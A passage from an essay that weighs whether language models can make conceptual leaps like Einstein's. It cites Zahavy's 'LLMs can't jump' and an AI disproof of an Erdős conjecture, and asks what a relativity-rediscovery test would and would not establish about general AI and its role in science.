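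Another objection is that language models will fail at any size. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes deduction, which draws out the consequences of a rule, from induction, which finds a rule in many examples, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of the jump to the assumptions themselves, because there was so little data to generalise from. This is the kind of claim Popper favoured, since one clear case of a language model making such a jump would refute it. The evidence from mathematics is mixed. An AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's in May 2026, and 张 quotes the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan as calling this a real conceptual advance, though one that still combined ideas already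 in the literature.

A pass would strongly support premise 1, that general AI is possible. It would be much weaker evidence that science needs general AI, because Einstein found general relativity without a computer. Testing that need would require choosing a problem that is still open and giving people with specialised tools a proper chance to solve it. A pass also would not show that the general route is cheaper, unless someone compared its cost with that of another route to the same theory.

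Failing the test wouldn't count against the two-step argument either, because a machine that fails is, by Hassabis's standard, not yet general. But if Hassabis and his critics agreed beforehand on the cutoff, the permitted hints and the number of attempts, a pass would establish when step one was complete. After that, nobody could excuse an unsolved problem by saying that the AI wasn't general enough.
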